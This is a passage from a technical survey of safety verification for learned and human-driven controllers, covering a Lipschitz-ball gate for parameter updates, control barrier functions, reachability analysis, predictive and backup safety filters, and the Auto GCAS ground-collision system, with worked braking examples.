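The successful alternative was a ball verifier. Scrivens starts from a version of the controller, θ₀, that has passed a full check on a fixed set of 100 routes and never comes closer to an obstacle than a margin m. Suppose that changing the parameters by a distance s moves the robot's path by at most L·s. The constant L is called a Lipschitz constant. The gate then accepts a new version only if its distance from θ₀ is less than

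r = m/L

The path moves by less than m, so the robot still misses every obstacle on those routes. In the main test, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, which gave a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 changes, and all of them were safe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the full simulation.

### Why the ball succeeds

Scrivens concludes that designers should build such gates on verification rather than classification. But the ball verifier is also a yes-or-no rule applied to parameters, so it meets the theorem's definition of a classifier. The theorem does not apply to it because the ball contains only safe changes, which makes the overlap premise false. Scrivens lists a similar exception, in which a classifier may succeed when designers restrict changes to a region they have already verified.

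Ten of the fifteen standard classifiers received all 240 parameters, so they had the data needed to compute a distance from θ₀, but not a radius within which everything is known to be safe. Examples alone cannot establish that radius, just as they cannot establish stopping distances at untried speeds. The designer calculates it from the margin and the Lipschitz constant. A classifier with the same centre and radius would make the same decisions as the ball verifier, so the gap between the two kinds of gate comes from what the designer knew beforehand.

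The two kinds of gate were also tested on changes of very different sizes. The classifiers in the main system were given random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter, while the ball verifier's successful run used 0.00033, about a thirtieth as much. With 240 parameters, a change at the larger setting typically has a length of 0.155, or 21 times the ball's radius. Scrivens matches the sizes in the "σ matched" row of a comparison with safe reinforcement learning methods. There the ball verifier accepted no unsafe changes, but it accepted no safe ones either, so it failed the second condition.

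The row below it lists 500 accepted changes for the ball. That comparison ran for only 200 steps, so the figure appears to come from the separate run with tiny changes. Every change proposed in that run was safe, and a gate that accepted everything would have scored the same.

A gate can also meet the second condition without the system getting any better, by accepting endless tiny changes around one fixed point. When Scrivens searched for improvements inside a single ball, performance rose by about 3 per cent. To go further, the system has to move to the edge of the ball, pass a new full check and start a new ball there. Ten rounds of this raised performance by about 10 per cent, but in the run that Scrivens prints in full, the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050.

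Another difficulty is that the Lipschitz constant, 44.57, is an estimate, obtained by trying 300 changes and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5. A change in an untested direction could have a larger effect. Scrivens also derives constants analytically for networks with up to 17,408 parameters and calls the guarantee unconditional for them. For the largest of these networks, the analytical constant is about 770 times the estimate, and the ball is smaller by the same factor. Scrivens bases the recommended sizes of change on the estimated radii, and changes of that size would almost never fall inside the analytical ball.

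An estimate can also be wrong. In a test with a simulated robot arm and added obstacles, the ball verifier accepted six unsafe changes out of 400 in one of five runs. The proof rules out such errors if its inputs are correct, so at least one input must have been wrong.

For large language models, every constant in the experiments is an estimate, and Scrivens calls computing proven ones the main open problem. The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The ball verifier accepted 158 steps without a full check, and all 42 full checks succeeded. But "safe" meant only that the model passed a test of 10 adversarial prompts. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and did not meet the safety standard at the end.

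## Invariant sets and barrier functions

Scrivens's full check covered only 100 fixed routes, and adding more routes would not have made it complete. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, points out that simulation can never test every behaviour of a system whose state varies continuously, and may miss unsafe ones. Control theorists avoid this problem by proving that the system cannot cross the boundary of a safe region. A system that starts inside the region therefore stays there forever, and they do not need to calculate its path.

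### Sets that a system cannot leave

A set of states is invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. For a car that brakes at exactly 5 m/s², one such set contains every state in which the distance d to a stationary obstacle is at least the stopping distance, v²/10. As the car brakes, d and the stopping distance both shrink at v metres per second, so a car that starts with enough room still has enough until it stops.

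Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the 1940s, the mathematician Nagumo proved that the set is invariant exactly when

dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0

At every point on the edge of the set, the system must move inwards or along the edge. The condition is needed only at the edge, because a system that moves continuously has to reach the edge before it can leave the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) reports that later researchers rediscovered this result several times.

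The theorem also requires the slope of h to be nonzero on the edge of the safe set. Suppose the state is a single number x that falls by 1 every second, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and the designer picks h = x³. Then dh/dt = −3x², which is zero at the edge, so the inequality holds there, but x still falls below zero. Ames and colleagues note that an earlier statement of their main theorem left out this requirement.

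### Arriving and avoiding

The Lyapunov functions mentioned earlier prove that a system converges to a target state. Such a function, V, is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases whenever the system is not at the target. The system may still do damage on the way. For example, a robot arm could hit a person while moving to the correct position. A barrier certificate proves that the system avoids unsafe states, but not that it reaches a target, so even a car that stays parked can easily have one.

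A Lyapunov function can also prove avoidance, because the system can never return to a higher value of V. But this forbids many harmless movements along with the dangerous ones. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed a function B that only has to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. Their signs are the reverse of those for h:

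- B is above zero in every unsafe state.
- B is at or below zero in every starting state.
- dB/dt ≤ 0 in every state and for every disturbance in the allowed set.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the car from the first section, whose full braking yields some deceleration w between 5 and 9 m/s², B = v²/10 − d is a certificate. Under full braking,

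dB/dt = v − v·w/5 = v(1 − w/5) ≤ 0

The disturbance may vary arbitrarily fast within its range, so this line covers a road whose grip changes every metre.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a weaker form of the third condition, which applies only where B = 0. Their theorem with this weaker condition is false as stated because it lacks the condition on the slope. If x falls steadily as before, B = −x³ meets all three requirements, but x still crosses into the unsafe region. The version listed above is sound but harder to satisfy.

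Finding B is usually the difficult part. If polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial B by requiring certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can't be negative. If the degrees of the polynomials are fixed, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Prajna later proved that, under some technical conditions, every safe system has a barrier certificate. But a failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe, because the certificate may lie outside the class of functions searched.

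Random disturbances require a different certificate. Suppose B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average. If B starts at 0.01, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.01. Prajna used this reasoning to bound the probability of failure over a whole run, which is the stronger of the two probabilistic guarantees in the first section.

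### Control barrier functions

Barrier certificates apply to a system whose controller is already fixed. A safety filter has to work with any controller attached to it, so its designer needs to know that a safe action is available in every state.

One could require an action with dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the safe set, but this is far too strict. The car would have to brake fully for an obstacle ten kilometres away, because its distance falls every second and only full braking shrinks the stopping distance as fast. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed the requirement to

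dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant (they also allow other increasing functions of h). A control barrier function is a function h for which, in every state of the safe set, some allowed action satisfies this inequality. The value of h may fall quickly when it is large, must fall more slowly as it shrinks, and may not fall at all at zero, where the inequality becomes Nagumo's condition.

To see why h never turns negative, multiply it by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate

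e^(αt) × (dh/dt + αh)

which is never negative, so the product never falls below its starting value. Hence

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

It is like a savings account whose owner may withdraw at most a tenth of the remaining balance each day, so the balance can keep shrinking but never reaches zero.

If noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, h is negative and the inequality requires it to rise, so a controller that can still satisfy the inequality there steers the system back towards the set. In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues also report a converse result that if some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set with a regular edge, then the function h that describes the set is a control barrier function for a suitable choice of α. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out any such set.

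### The filter as a small optimisation

The filter receives a proposed action, u_p, and solves a small problem at each moment:

choose u to minimise (u − u_p)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

In most models of machines, the action enters the rate of change linearly. The inequality is then linear in u, and the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. If the proposed action satisfies the inequality, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality.

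For the car, let u now be the acceleration in m/s², negative when braking, and let a = 5. The barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Since d falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate u,

dh/dt = −v − v·u/a

Substituting this into the inequality and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1)

At 50 metres and 20 m/s, h is 10. With α = 0.5 per second, αh/v is 0.25, so u can be at most −3.75. This means the car must brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder. The table applies the filter to two drivers at 20 m/s, one who wants to speed up slightly and one who is already braking.

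| Distance (m) | h (m) | Highest allowed u | Result if the driver proposes +1 | Result if the driver proposes −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | +5 | +1 | −4 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −4 |
| 50 | 10 | −3.75 | −3.75 | −4 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The filter never requires more than the guaranteed 5 m/s² while h is at or above zero, because full braking keeps h constant and so always satisfies the inequality. The constant α determines how early the filter requires braking. At 50 metres, α = 0.1 would require braking at 4.75 m/s², while α = 2 would not yet require any braking.

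The case where the car is stationary and touching the obstacle needs separate treatment. Both d and v are then zero, and the inequality holds for every u because nothing is moving at that instant, so the filter would let the car accelerate. The theorem excludes this case because it requires the controller's output to vary continuously with the state (strictly, to be Lipschitz continuous), and here the output jumps. In the exact model, a car that starts with h above zero never quite reaches this state, but a designer should still add a rule that holds the brakes there.

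### Any driver will do

The filter minimises a quantity that depends on the proposal u_p, but the proof uses only the inequality, which does not contain u_p. The proof therefore holds whether the driver is a person, a formula or a neural network trained entirely on dry roads. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the filter works regardless of the controller's design. The proof still holds after a software update to the driver, as long as nobody changes the filter and the brakes still give 5 m/s².

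Unlike the learning guards, this filter gives a guarantee in advance. The driver who settled on 35 metres after near misses would have had to keep at least 40 with this filter from the first day, before any near miss. But the proof covers only the hazard described by h, so a car with this filter could still drive round a stopped school bus.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this approach over five flights of a modified F-16 fighter, in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. The limits held in all 14 test scenarios. The filter uses barrier functions, but instead of solving a quadratic program it blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, as the next section explains. Alone, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 per cent. The flights are more useful as evidence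 that the model and the software suited a real aircraft, which no proof could establish.

### Allowing for disturbances

If disturbances affect the system, the chosen action has to satisfy the inequality for all of them:

dh/dt ≥ −αh for every w in W

It is enough to check the worst case. Suppose the car's brakes can deliver any deceleration up to 5 m/s² on the flat, but the road may slope by up to 5 per cent. Gravity then adds or removes up to about 0.5 m/s². The worst case is the steepest downhill slope, where the car can decelerate at no more than about 4.5 m/s².

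Tightening the inequality alone isn't enough. With the old h, the edge of the safe set would require braking at 5.5 m/s², which the car can't do. The designer also has to recompute the barrier with a = 4.5, which raises the minimum distance at 20 m/s from 40 to 44.4 metres. The filter's rule becomes

u ≤ 4.5(αh/v − 1) − 0.5

At 50 metres, h is now 5.6, and the filter requires braking at about 4.4 m/s² instead of 3.75. At the edge it requires exactly 5 m/s².

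In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) tested a robust filter on a real quadcopter, treating model errors as disturbances. The filter outperformed a version that ignored them. The researchers suggest engineers can estimate bounds on the disturbances from measurements. Even a filter without a robust design has some tolerance for small errors. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) analysed how barrier functions perform when the real dynamics differ from the model.

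### When no action is good enough

A function that describes the safe states correctly may still not be a control barrier function, because the machine may be too weak to satisfy the inequality. Ames and colleagues give the example of a car that follows another with h = D − τv, where D is the distance between them and τ is a minimum time gap. At 20 m/s, a gap of two seconds is 40 metres, which is also the stopping distance of a car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s². But if the car ahead stops instantly at that moment, the inequality requires u ≤ −v/τ, or braking at at least 10 m/s². The quadratic program then has no solution, and the software has to choose an action that the proof doesn't cover.

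Using the plain distance, h = d, causes a different problem. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain u, so the inequality can't tell the filter how hard to brake. The usual remedy applies the inequality twice. The first step limits the speed to v ≤ p·d for some constant p, and the second treats p·d − v as a new barrier, which gives

u ≤ p²d − 2pv

At the edge, where d = v/p, this requires braking at p·v. With p = 0.5, the minimum distance at 20 m/s is again 40 metres, but the required braking is also back to 10 m/s². With p = 0.25, the required braking falls to 5 m/s², but the minimum distance doubles to 80 metres, and at 30 m/s the brakes would again be too weak.

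The barrier d − v²/(2a) avoids both problems because it already includes the limit on braking. It follows a method in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues, which involves choosing an evasive manoeuvre, calculating how close it would bring the system to harm, and using that margin as h. For more complicated machines, the largest possible safe set is much harder to find, a problem the next section covers. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that establish in advance whether the filter will always have a solution within the actuators' limits.

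### Getting stuck

A filter can keep a machine safe and also stop it from doing its job. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, simulated a robot that can move in any direction across a plane. Its target is at the origin, with a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred three units above it. The robot's controller corrects sideways errors more strongly than vertical ones, so a robot that starts above the obstacle lines up with the target first and ends up directly above the obstacle. There the controller's command would drive it straight into the obstacle, and the closest action the filter permits is to stand still. If something nudges the robot sideways, it returns to the same spot.

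Tuning the filter doesn't remove such points. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen et al., 2025) shows that they lie on the edge of the safe set and stay in the same places whatever h or α the designer uses to describe that set. For a single bounded obstacle in a plane, the paper proves under mild conditions that at least one such point always exists. The point may be harmless in practice if the robot gets stuck there only when it approaches along one exact path. But the paper also gives an obstacle shape that traps the robot under every controller that would otherwise bring it to the target. In three dimensions, the filtered system can circle an obstacle endlessly.

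Changing the optimisation problem can help. Reis and colleagues added a condition that keeps the controller's pull from lining up with the obstacle, which removed the trap in their simulations. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) presents a modified program that eliminates all unwanted resting points in the interior of the safe set and some of those on its edge. A remaining resting point is a nuisance if it stops a warehouse robot behind a shelf, but a serious problem for an aircraft, which has to keep moving.

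### Hidden variables

The most serious failure happens when the filter does exactly what the theorem promises while another part of the system runs out of control. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, give an example with three state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + x₃

The safety requirement is x₁ ≥ 0. We can think of x₁ as the distance from a wall, x₂ as the speed away from it and x₃ as the temperature of some component relative to normal. Without control, x₃ grows from any positive value, so the controller has to keep it low by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative, which means moving quickly towards the wall.

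The filter forbids exactly that. It applies the barrier inequality twice, as for the car, and the first step keeps x₂ at or above −2x₁. It follows that

3x₁ + x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 0

and x₃ grows at least as fast as eᵗ once it is positive. If it starts at 0.1, it passes 2,000 within ten seconds. In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, the original controller brought all three variables to rest and never violated x₁ ≥ 0. The filter stepped in anyway, because x₁ was falling faster than the inequality allowed, and x₃ then grew without limit. The filter had made a working system fail.

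Choi and colleagues call the property that prevents this a minimum-phase condition, after a similar one in older control theory. Roughly, the barrier must have some permitted behaviour under which the remaining variables settle. In a linear system with one input, those variables have to settle by themselves, and if they don't, Choi and colleagues advise against using the filter. A second input can help. When they added one that acts directly on x₃, the filter could keep x₁ safe and x₃ bounded.

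Their analysis assumes unlimited actuators, and they expect real limits to make the hidden variables harder to stabilise. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) describes a related failure in which the control effort required by the filter grows without bound. Neither failure contradicts the theorem, because x₁ never went below zero and the designer had left x₃ out of the specification.

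## Reachable sets, predictive filters and backup controllers

The car's barrier function, d − v²/(2a), was easy to find because full braking is clearly the best response to an obstacle straight ahead. For most machines, the best response is much less clear. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) note in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that constructing a valid barrier function is still difficult for general nonlinear systems with disturbances and limited actuators. Engineers can instead compute in advance which states are safe, search for one safe plan at each moment, or rely on an emergency manoeuvre they have already checked.

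### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative when the state is unsafe. For the car, m(x) is the distance d. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system ever reaches from x when the controller acts to make that minimum as large as possible and the disturbance acts to make it as small as possible. If V(x) is zero or more, the controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance in the set.

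A computer can work out V backwards. With no steps left to play, the smallest margin is the present one:

V₀(x) = m(x)

With k + 1 steps left, it is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is lower:

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ m(x), max_u min_w Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }

The controller chooses u first, and the disturbance then chooses w. The disturbance can depend on the controller's actions so far but not on later ones (Paudel and Borquez, 2026, *Estimation-Aware Reachability*). This order favours the disturbance, so the result errs on the side of safety.

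For the car in the first section, u is the fraction of full braking and w is the deceleration that full braking gives, between 5 and 9 m/s². The table shows the recursion for a car at 20 m/s, in one-second steps.

| Seconds ahead | V at distance d | Shortest distance that counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | d | 0 m |
| 1 | d − 17.5 | 17.5 m |
| 2 | d − 30 | 30 m |
| 3 | d − 37.5 | 37.5 m |
| 4 or more | d − 40 | 40 m |

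The numbers stop changing after four seconds because the car has stopped by then. To see that the same happens at every speed, put V = d − v²/(2a) into the right-hand side, with a = 5. If the car covers a distance s during a step, V changes in that step by

s × (w·u/a − 1)

The controller's best choice is u = 1, and the worst disturbance is then w = a, which makes the change zero, so the recursion returns the same function. Requiring V ≥ 0 gives the familiar stopping-distance condition, d ≥ v²/(2a), without anyone having to supply the formula.

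The table also shows the danger of too short a horizon. A designer who looked only two seconds ahead would approve a distance of 30 metres, from which the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s just as the two seconds end. Unless the horizon is long enough for V to settle, the guarantee covers only the period up to the horizon.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs partial differential equation. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon. The simplest filter leaves the controller alone outside the tube and switches to the best evasive action at its edge. This filter would let the car's driver do anything until 40 metres and would then apply full braking, whereas the barrier filter with α = 0.5 begins to require braking at 80 metres. Borquez and colleagues point out that this sudden switching makes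 machines jerk back and forth. They therefore compute every safe action in a given state, not just the best one, which lets a designer choose a smoother response.

### The cost of the grid

The usual way to solve the equation is to store V on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs 10¹². At four bytes per point, the larger grid takes up four terabytes. A standard model of a quadcopter has 12 variables and would need 10²⁴ points. A computer that updated a billion points a second would take about 32 million years for one step of the recursion.

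Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network. Training picks random states and times and penalises the network wherever its output violates the equation, so it needs no solved examples. Borquez and colleagues used DeepReach for a simulated rocket with six state variables that had to reach a landing pad. This is the same mathematical problem as avoiding a hazard, except that the target is a goal. Training took about two hours on one graphics processor.

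The network satisfies the equation only approximately, so it loses the worst-case guarantee. Paudel and Borquez measured the error on part of a pursuit problem small enough to also solve on a grid of about 10 million points. The network marked between 3.9 and 8.5 per cent of the unsafe set computed on the grid as safe.

Engineers can recover a statistical guarantee by testing the network in simulation. Borquez and colleagues used scenario optimisation to compute a bound on the network's error that holds with high confidence. In a simple version, the designer draws random states that the network marks as safe and simulates the system from each one. If 3,000 simulations produce no failures, the designer can conclude by the rule of three, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one in 1,000 such states are wrongly marked. If some simulations fail, the designer can count states as safe only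 when V is somewhat above zero, then test again with fresh states.

This is a PAC guarantee of the kind described earlier, and it is much cheaper than road testing because the failures are simulated. But it applies to states drawn at random, which is not how a filtered system visits them. A driver who keeps pressing the accelerator repeatedly takes the car to the edge of the safe set, where small errors in V matter most.

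### When the state is an estimate

The game also assumes that the controller knows the state exactly, but real machines have to estimate it from noisy sensors. Paudel and Borquez simulated a quadcopter flying past an obstacle in a vertical plane, with wind and an uncertain position. Without a filter, it hit the obstacle in all 2,000 runs. With a standard reachability filter acting on the estimated position, it still hit the obstacle in 70.8 per cent of runs, because the filter intervened too late.

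The paper's own method adds the uncertainty of the estimate to the state, raising the number of variables from six to nine. It treats surprising measurements, within limits, as further moves by the opponent, and enlarges the obstacle by κ times the current uncertainty. The table compares this method with the simpler remedy of enlarging the standard filter's unsafe region by a fixed margin.

| Filter | Collisions, κ = 2 | Collisions, κ = 3 | Distance from obstacle's centre when the filter first acts, κ = 3 |
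|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | 4.2% | 0.2% | 1.29 m |
| Fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 1.63 m |
| Paudel and Borquez's method | 1.55% | 0% | 1.41 m |

A generous fixed margin was therefore just as safe here, though the new method had the advantage of interfering later. In a pursuit game the new method was safer, with 0.1 to 2.5 per cent of runs ending in a collision, compared with 4.1 to 7.2 per cent for even the larger fixed margin. This required an unsafe region 14 to 37 times larger on average than the standard one, and the filter intervened in at least 91 per cent of runs. Paudel and Borquez deliberately made the sensor noise large, so the differences would be smaller with good sensors.

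Their theorem guarantees that, at any given moment, the system is outside the obstacle with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent when κ is 3 and 86.5 per cent when κ is 2. This is the weaker kind of probabilistic guarantee from the first section, and Paudel and Borquez leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work. The theorem assumes that position errors follow a normal distribution with the spread that the estimator reports. It applies to the exact value function, but the filters they tested used a neural network's approximation of it.

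### One safe plan at a time

Keeping a car safe on a particular road only requires a safe path from its current state, not a calculation of which of 10¹² states are safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, used this idea to build a predictive safety filter, so that any learning algorithm could control a machine with physical limits. Such a filter needs an end set, which is an invariant set of safe states with a known controller that keeps the system inside it. For the car, the end set can be every state in which it is standing still and has not passed the obstacle, and the controller holds the brakes.

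At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It receives the action that the driver or learning algorithm proposes.
2. It searches for a plan of N actions that begins with the proposed action, passes only through safe states and finishes in the end set.
3. If no such plan exists, it looks for one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal.
4. It carries out the first action and stores the rest of the plan. If the search fails, it carries out the next action of the last stored plan.

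Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the filter acts ten times a second and plans five seconds ahead, and the brakes slow the car at exactly 5 m/s². At 50 metres, the driver proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the car would be at 48 metres and need 40.4 metres to stop, so the filter allows it. At 42 metres, the same proposal would leave the car only 40 metres to stop when it needs 40.4, so the filter substitutes the closest action with a valid plan, which is to coast. At the next step, only full braking has a valid plan.

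To prove that a plan always exists, suppose that the filter has a valid plan at some step, with actions u₀, …, u₍N−1₎ leading through safe states x₁, …, x₍N₎, and with x₍N₎ in the end set. The system carries out u₀ and arrives at x₁. From there, the remaining N − 1 actions still lead safely to x₍N₎, and the end set's controller can add one more action that keeps the system inside the end set. These N actions form a valid plan from x₁. Therefore, if the filter has a valid plan at one step, it has one at every later step.

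Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. It requires a valid plan at the start, but after that the computer doesn't have to find the best plan, or even a new one. The filter can use the remaining actions of its previous plan and add a final action from the end set's controller. A slow or failed search can therefore make the car brake unnecessarily but cannot make it crash.

The driver's freedom depends on the horizon and the end set. With a three-second horizon, the car could never exceed 15 m/s, even on an empty road, because from a higher speed it could not stop within the plan. A larger end set removes this limit. If the designer already knows that every state with d ≥ v²/(2a) is safe under full braking, those states can form the end set, and a one-step plan is enough.

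The proof also assumes that the system arrives exactly at x₁. With disturbances it may arrive somewhere else, where the old plan no longer works. Designers can allow for this by leaving a margin around the planned path large enough to absorb every disturbance in the set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter uses a model learned from data and accounts for uncertainty that varies with the state and the action. Errors can still exceed the allowed range, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. That solution steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

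### Several proposals at once

A filter that stays close to a single proposal can leave a machine safe but stuck, like the robot behind the round obstacle in the previous section. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, consider controllers that offer several manoeuvres with different weights. In their simulations, four neural networks each proposed a path to a different parking space. The filter combines the four proposals into one probability distribution and looks for the safe path with the highest probability density.

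In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the spaces that the networks initially preferred. A filter that followed only the preferred proposal never reached a space in those 50 scenarios, while the new filter reached one in all 50 when it planned two seconds ahead. It succeeded in 99 of the 100 scenarios overall. None of the filters caused a collision. On a fast desktop computer, the computation took about 80 of the 100 milliseconds available for each simulation step.

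Jun and Joa do not require plans to end in an invariant set, and they state that their filter does not guarantee recursive feasibility. The lack of collisions is good evidence that the filter works in these car parks, but weak evidence that it would work for faster vehicles. The simulated car moved at 3 m/s or less among stationary obstacles and reached any commanded speed, including zero, within a single step, so it could always stop safely. A car at 20 m/s that plans two seconds ahead can find a collision-free plan and still be unable to stop in time.

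### A verified backup

In the third method, engineers write one backup manoeuvre in advance, such as full braking, and verify it thoroughly, so the system doesn't have to search for one while running. A monitor watches the main controller, which can be complex and does not need to be verified. Before allowing an action, the monitor predicts the next state and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. It allows the action only if the backup would still bring the system to safety, and otherwise starts the backup immediately.

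The proof is the same as for predictive filters, with the backup manoeuvre as the stored plan. Computer scientists call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, and engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. The aviation standard for it, ASTM F3269, covers ways to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) describe how NASA used the approach in software meant to work on many types of aircraft.

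The choice of backup determines how early the monitor intervenes. With full braking at 5 m/s², it intervenes 40 metres from the obstacle, as in the game, but with gentler braking at 3 m/s² it has to intervene at 67 metres. Neither backup includes steering round the obstacle, which might save a car that is already too close to stop.

A filter can also blend the two controllers instead of switching between them, as in the F-16 flights described in the previous section. Suppose the driver has full control when the backup would stop the car with 20 metres to spare, and that this share falls steadily to zero as the spare distance does. A driver at 50 metres and 20 m/s has 10 metres to spare and so keeps half of the control. If the driver proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² and the backup brakes at 5 m/s², the car brakes at 2 m/s². The backup has full control once there is no distance to spare, so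 the car still stops in time.

### Ground collision avoidance

The best-known backup system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed with Lockheed Martin and NASA. The unverified controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in an Air Force magazine, describes how the system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with an onboard digital terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

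Shapiro describes a student pilot who passed out during a turn at more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system recovered it.

The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. A fighter pilot has to fly low, dive at targets and keep close formation, so a system that intervened early would be useless. A stronger manoeuvre lets the system intervene later. At the same speed, a 5 g pull-up bends the flight path about four times as sharply as a 2 g pull-up, because one g of each only offsets gravity.

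The laboratory's tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.18 per cent under similar conditions. F-16s received the system from 2014 and F-35s from 2019, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, which comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel will install it on its F-16s. The US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

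These pilots would very probably have died without Auto GCAS, which shows that the architecture works in a demanding setting. But a count of saves leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't give a failure rate. The evidence for the system's reliability is also empirical, since these published figures come from tests and service rather than from a theorem.

The choice of which hazard to protect against also came from experience. The technology worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped after a misleading analysis of accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a physician and pilot, re-examined the accident reports in relation to hours flown. He found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late to avoid the ground or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults. The system can prevent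 such a crash even on a mountain that no pilot has hit before.

Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which according to Wetsig account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The laboratory has developed a combined system to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions, but when Wetsig wrote, the system lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

### A small aircraft in the mountains

Civilian pilots could benefit too, but small aircraft are harder to protect because their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested a NASA system that chooses whether to climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. In more than 60,000 simulated conditions with a model of a Cessna 172, it prevented 98.45 per cent of collisions. Many of the failures happened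 in steep mountains or close to the speed at which the wing stops producing enough lift.

Some failures may be due specifically to prediction errors in left turns. The system predicted the aircraft's path accurately in most conditions, but in left turns its predictions drifted away from the simulated path. Left-turning recoveries succeeded in 96.61 per cent of cases, compared with 98.78 per cent for right-turning ones. A backup system's guarantee can fail in this way even if the monitor applies its rule perfectly, because the recovery may start too late if the aircraft doesn't follow the predicted path.

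The system also intervened too often. Hook and colleagues replayed more than 8,000 real flights and found that 34.05 per cent would have had at least one unnecessary recovery, mostly near airports, where aircraft have good reason to fly towards the ground. LeClair and colleagues saw few such activations in 61 hours of flight tests with NASA's software, but they found critical deficiencies in it. They warn that pilots often ignore or switch off systems that raise too many false alarms. They also note that any safety system can itself cause harm. An unneeded climb just after take-off could be one example.

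### Choosing a method

All three methods require that the system always have a safe way out, but each needs something different from the designer.

| | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Predictive filter | Backup controller |
|---|---|---|---|
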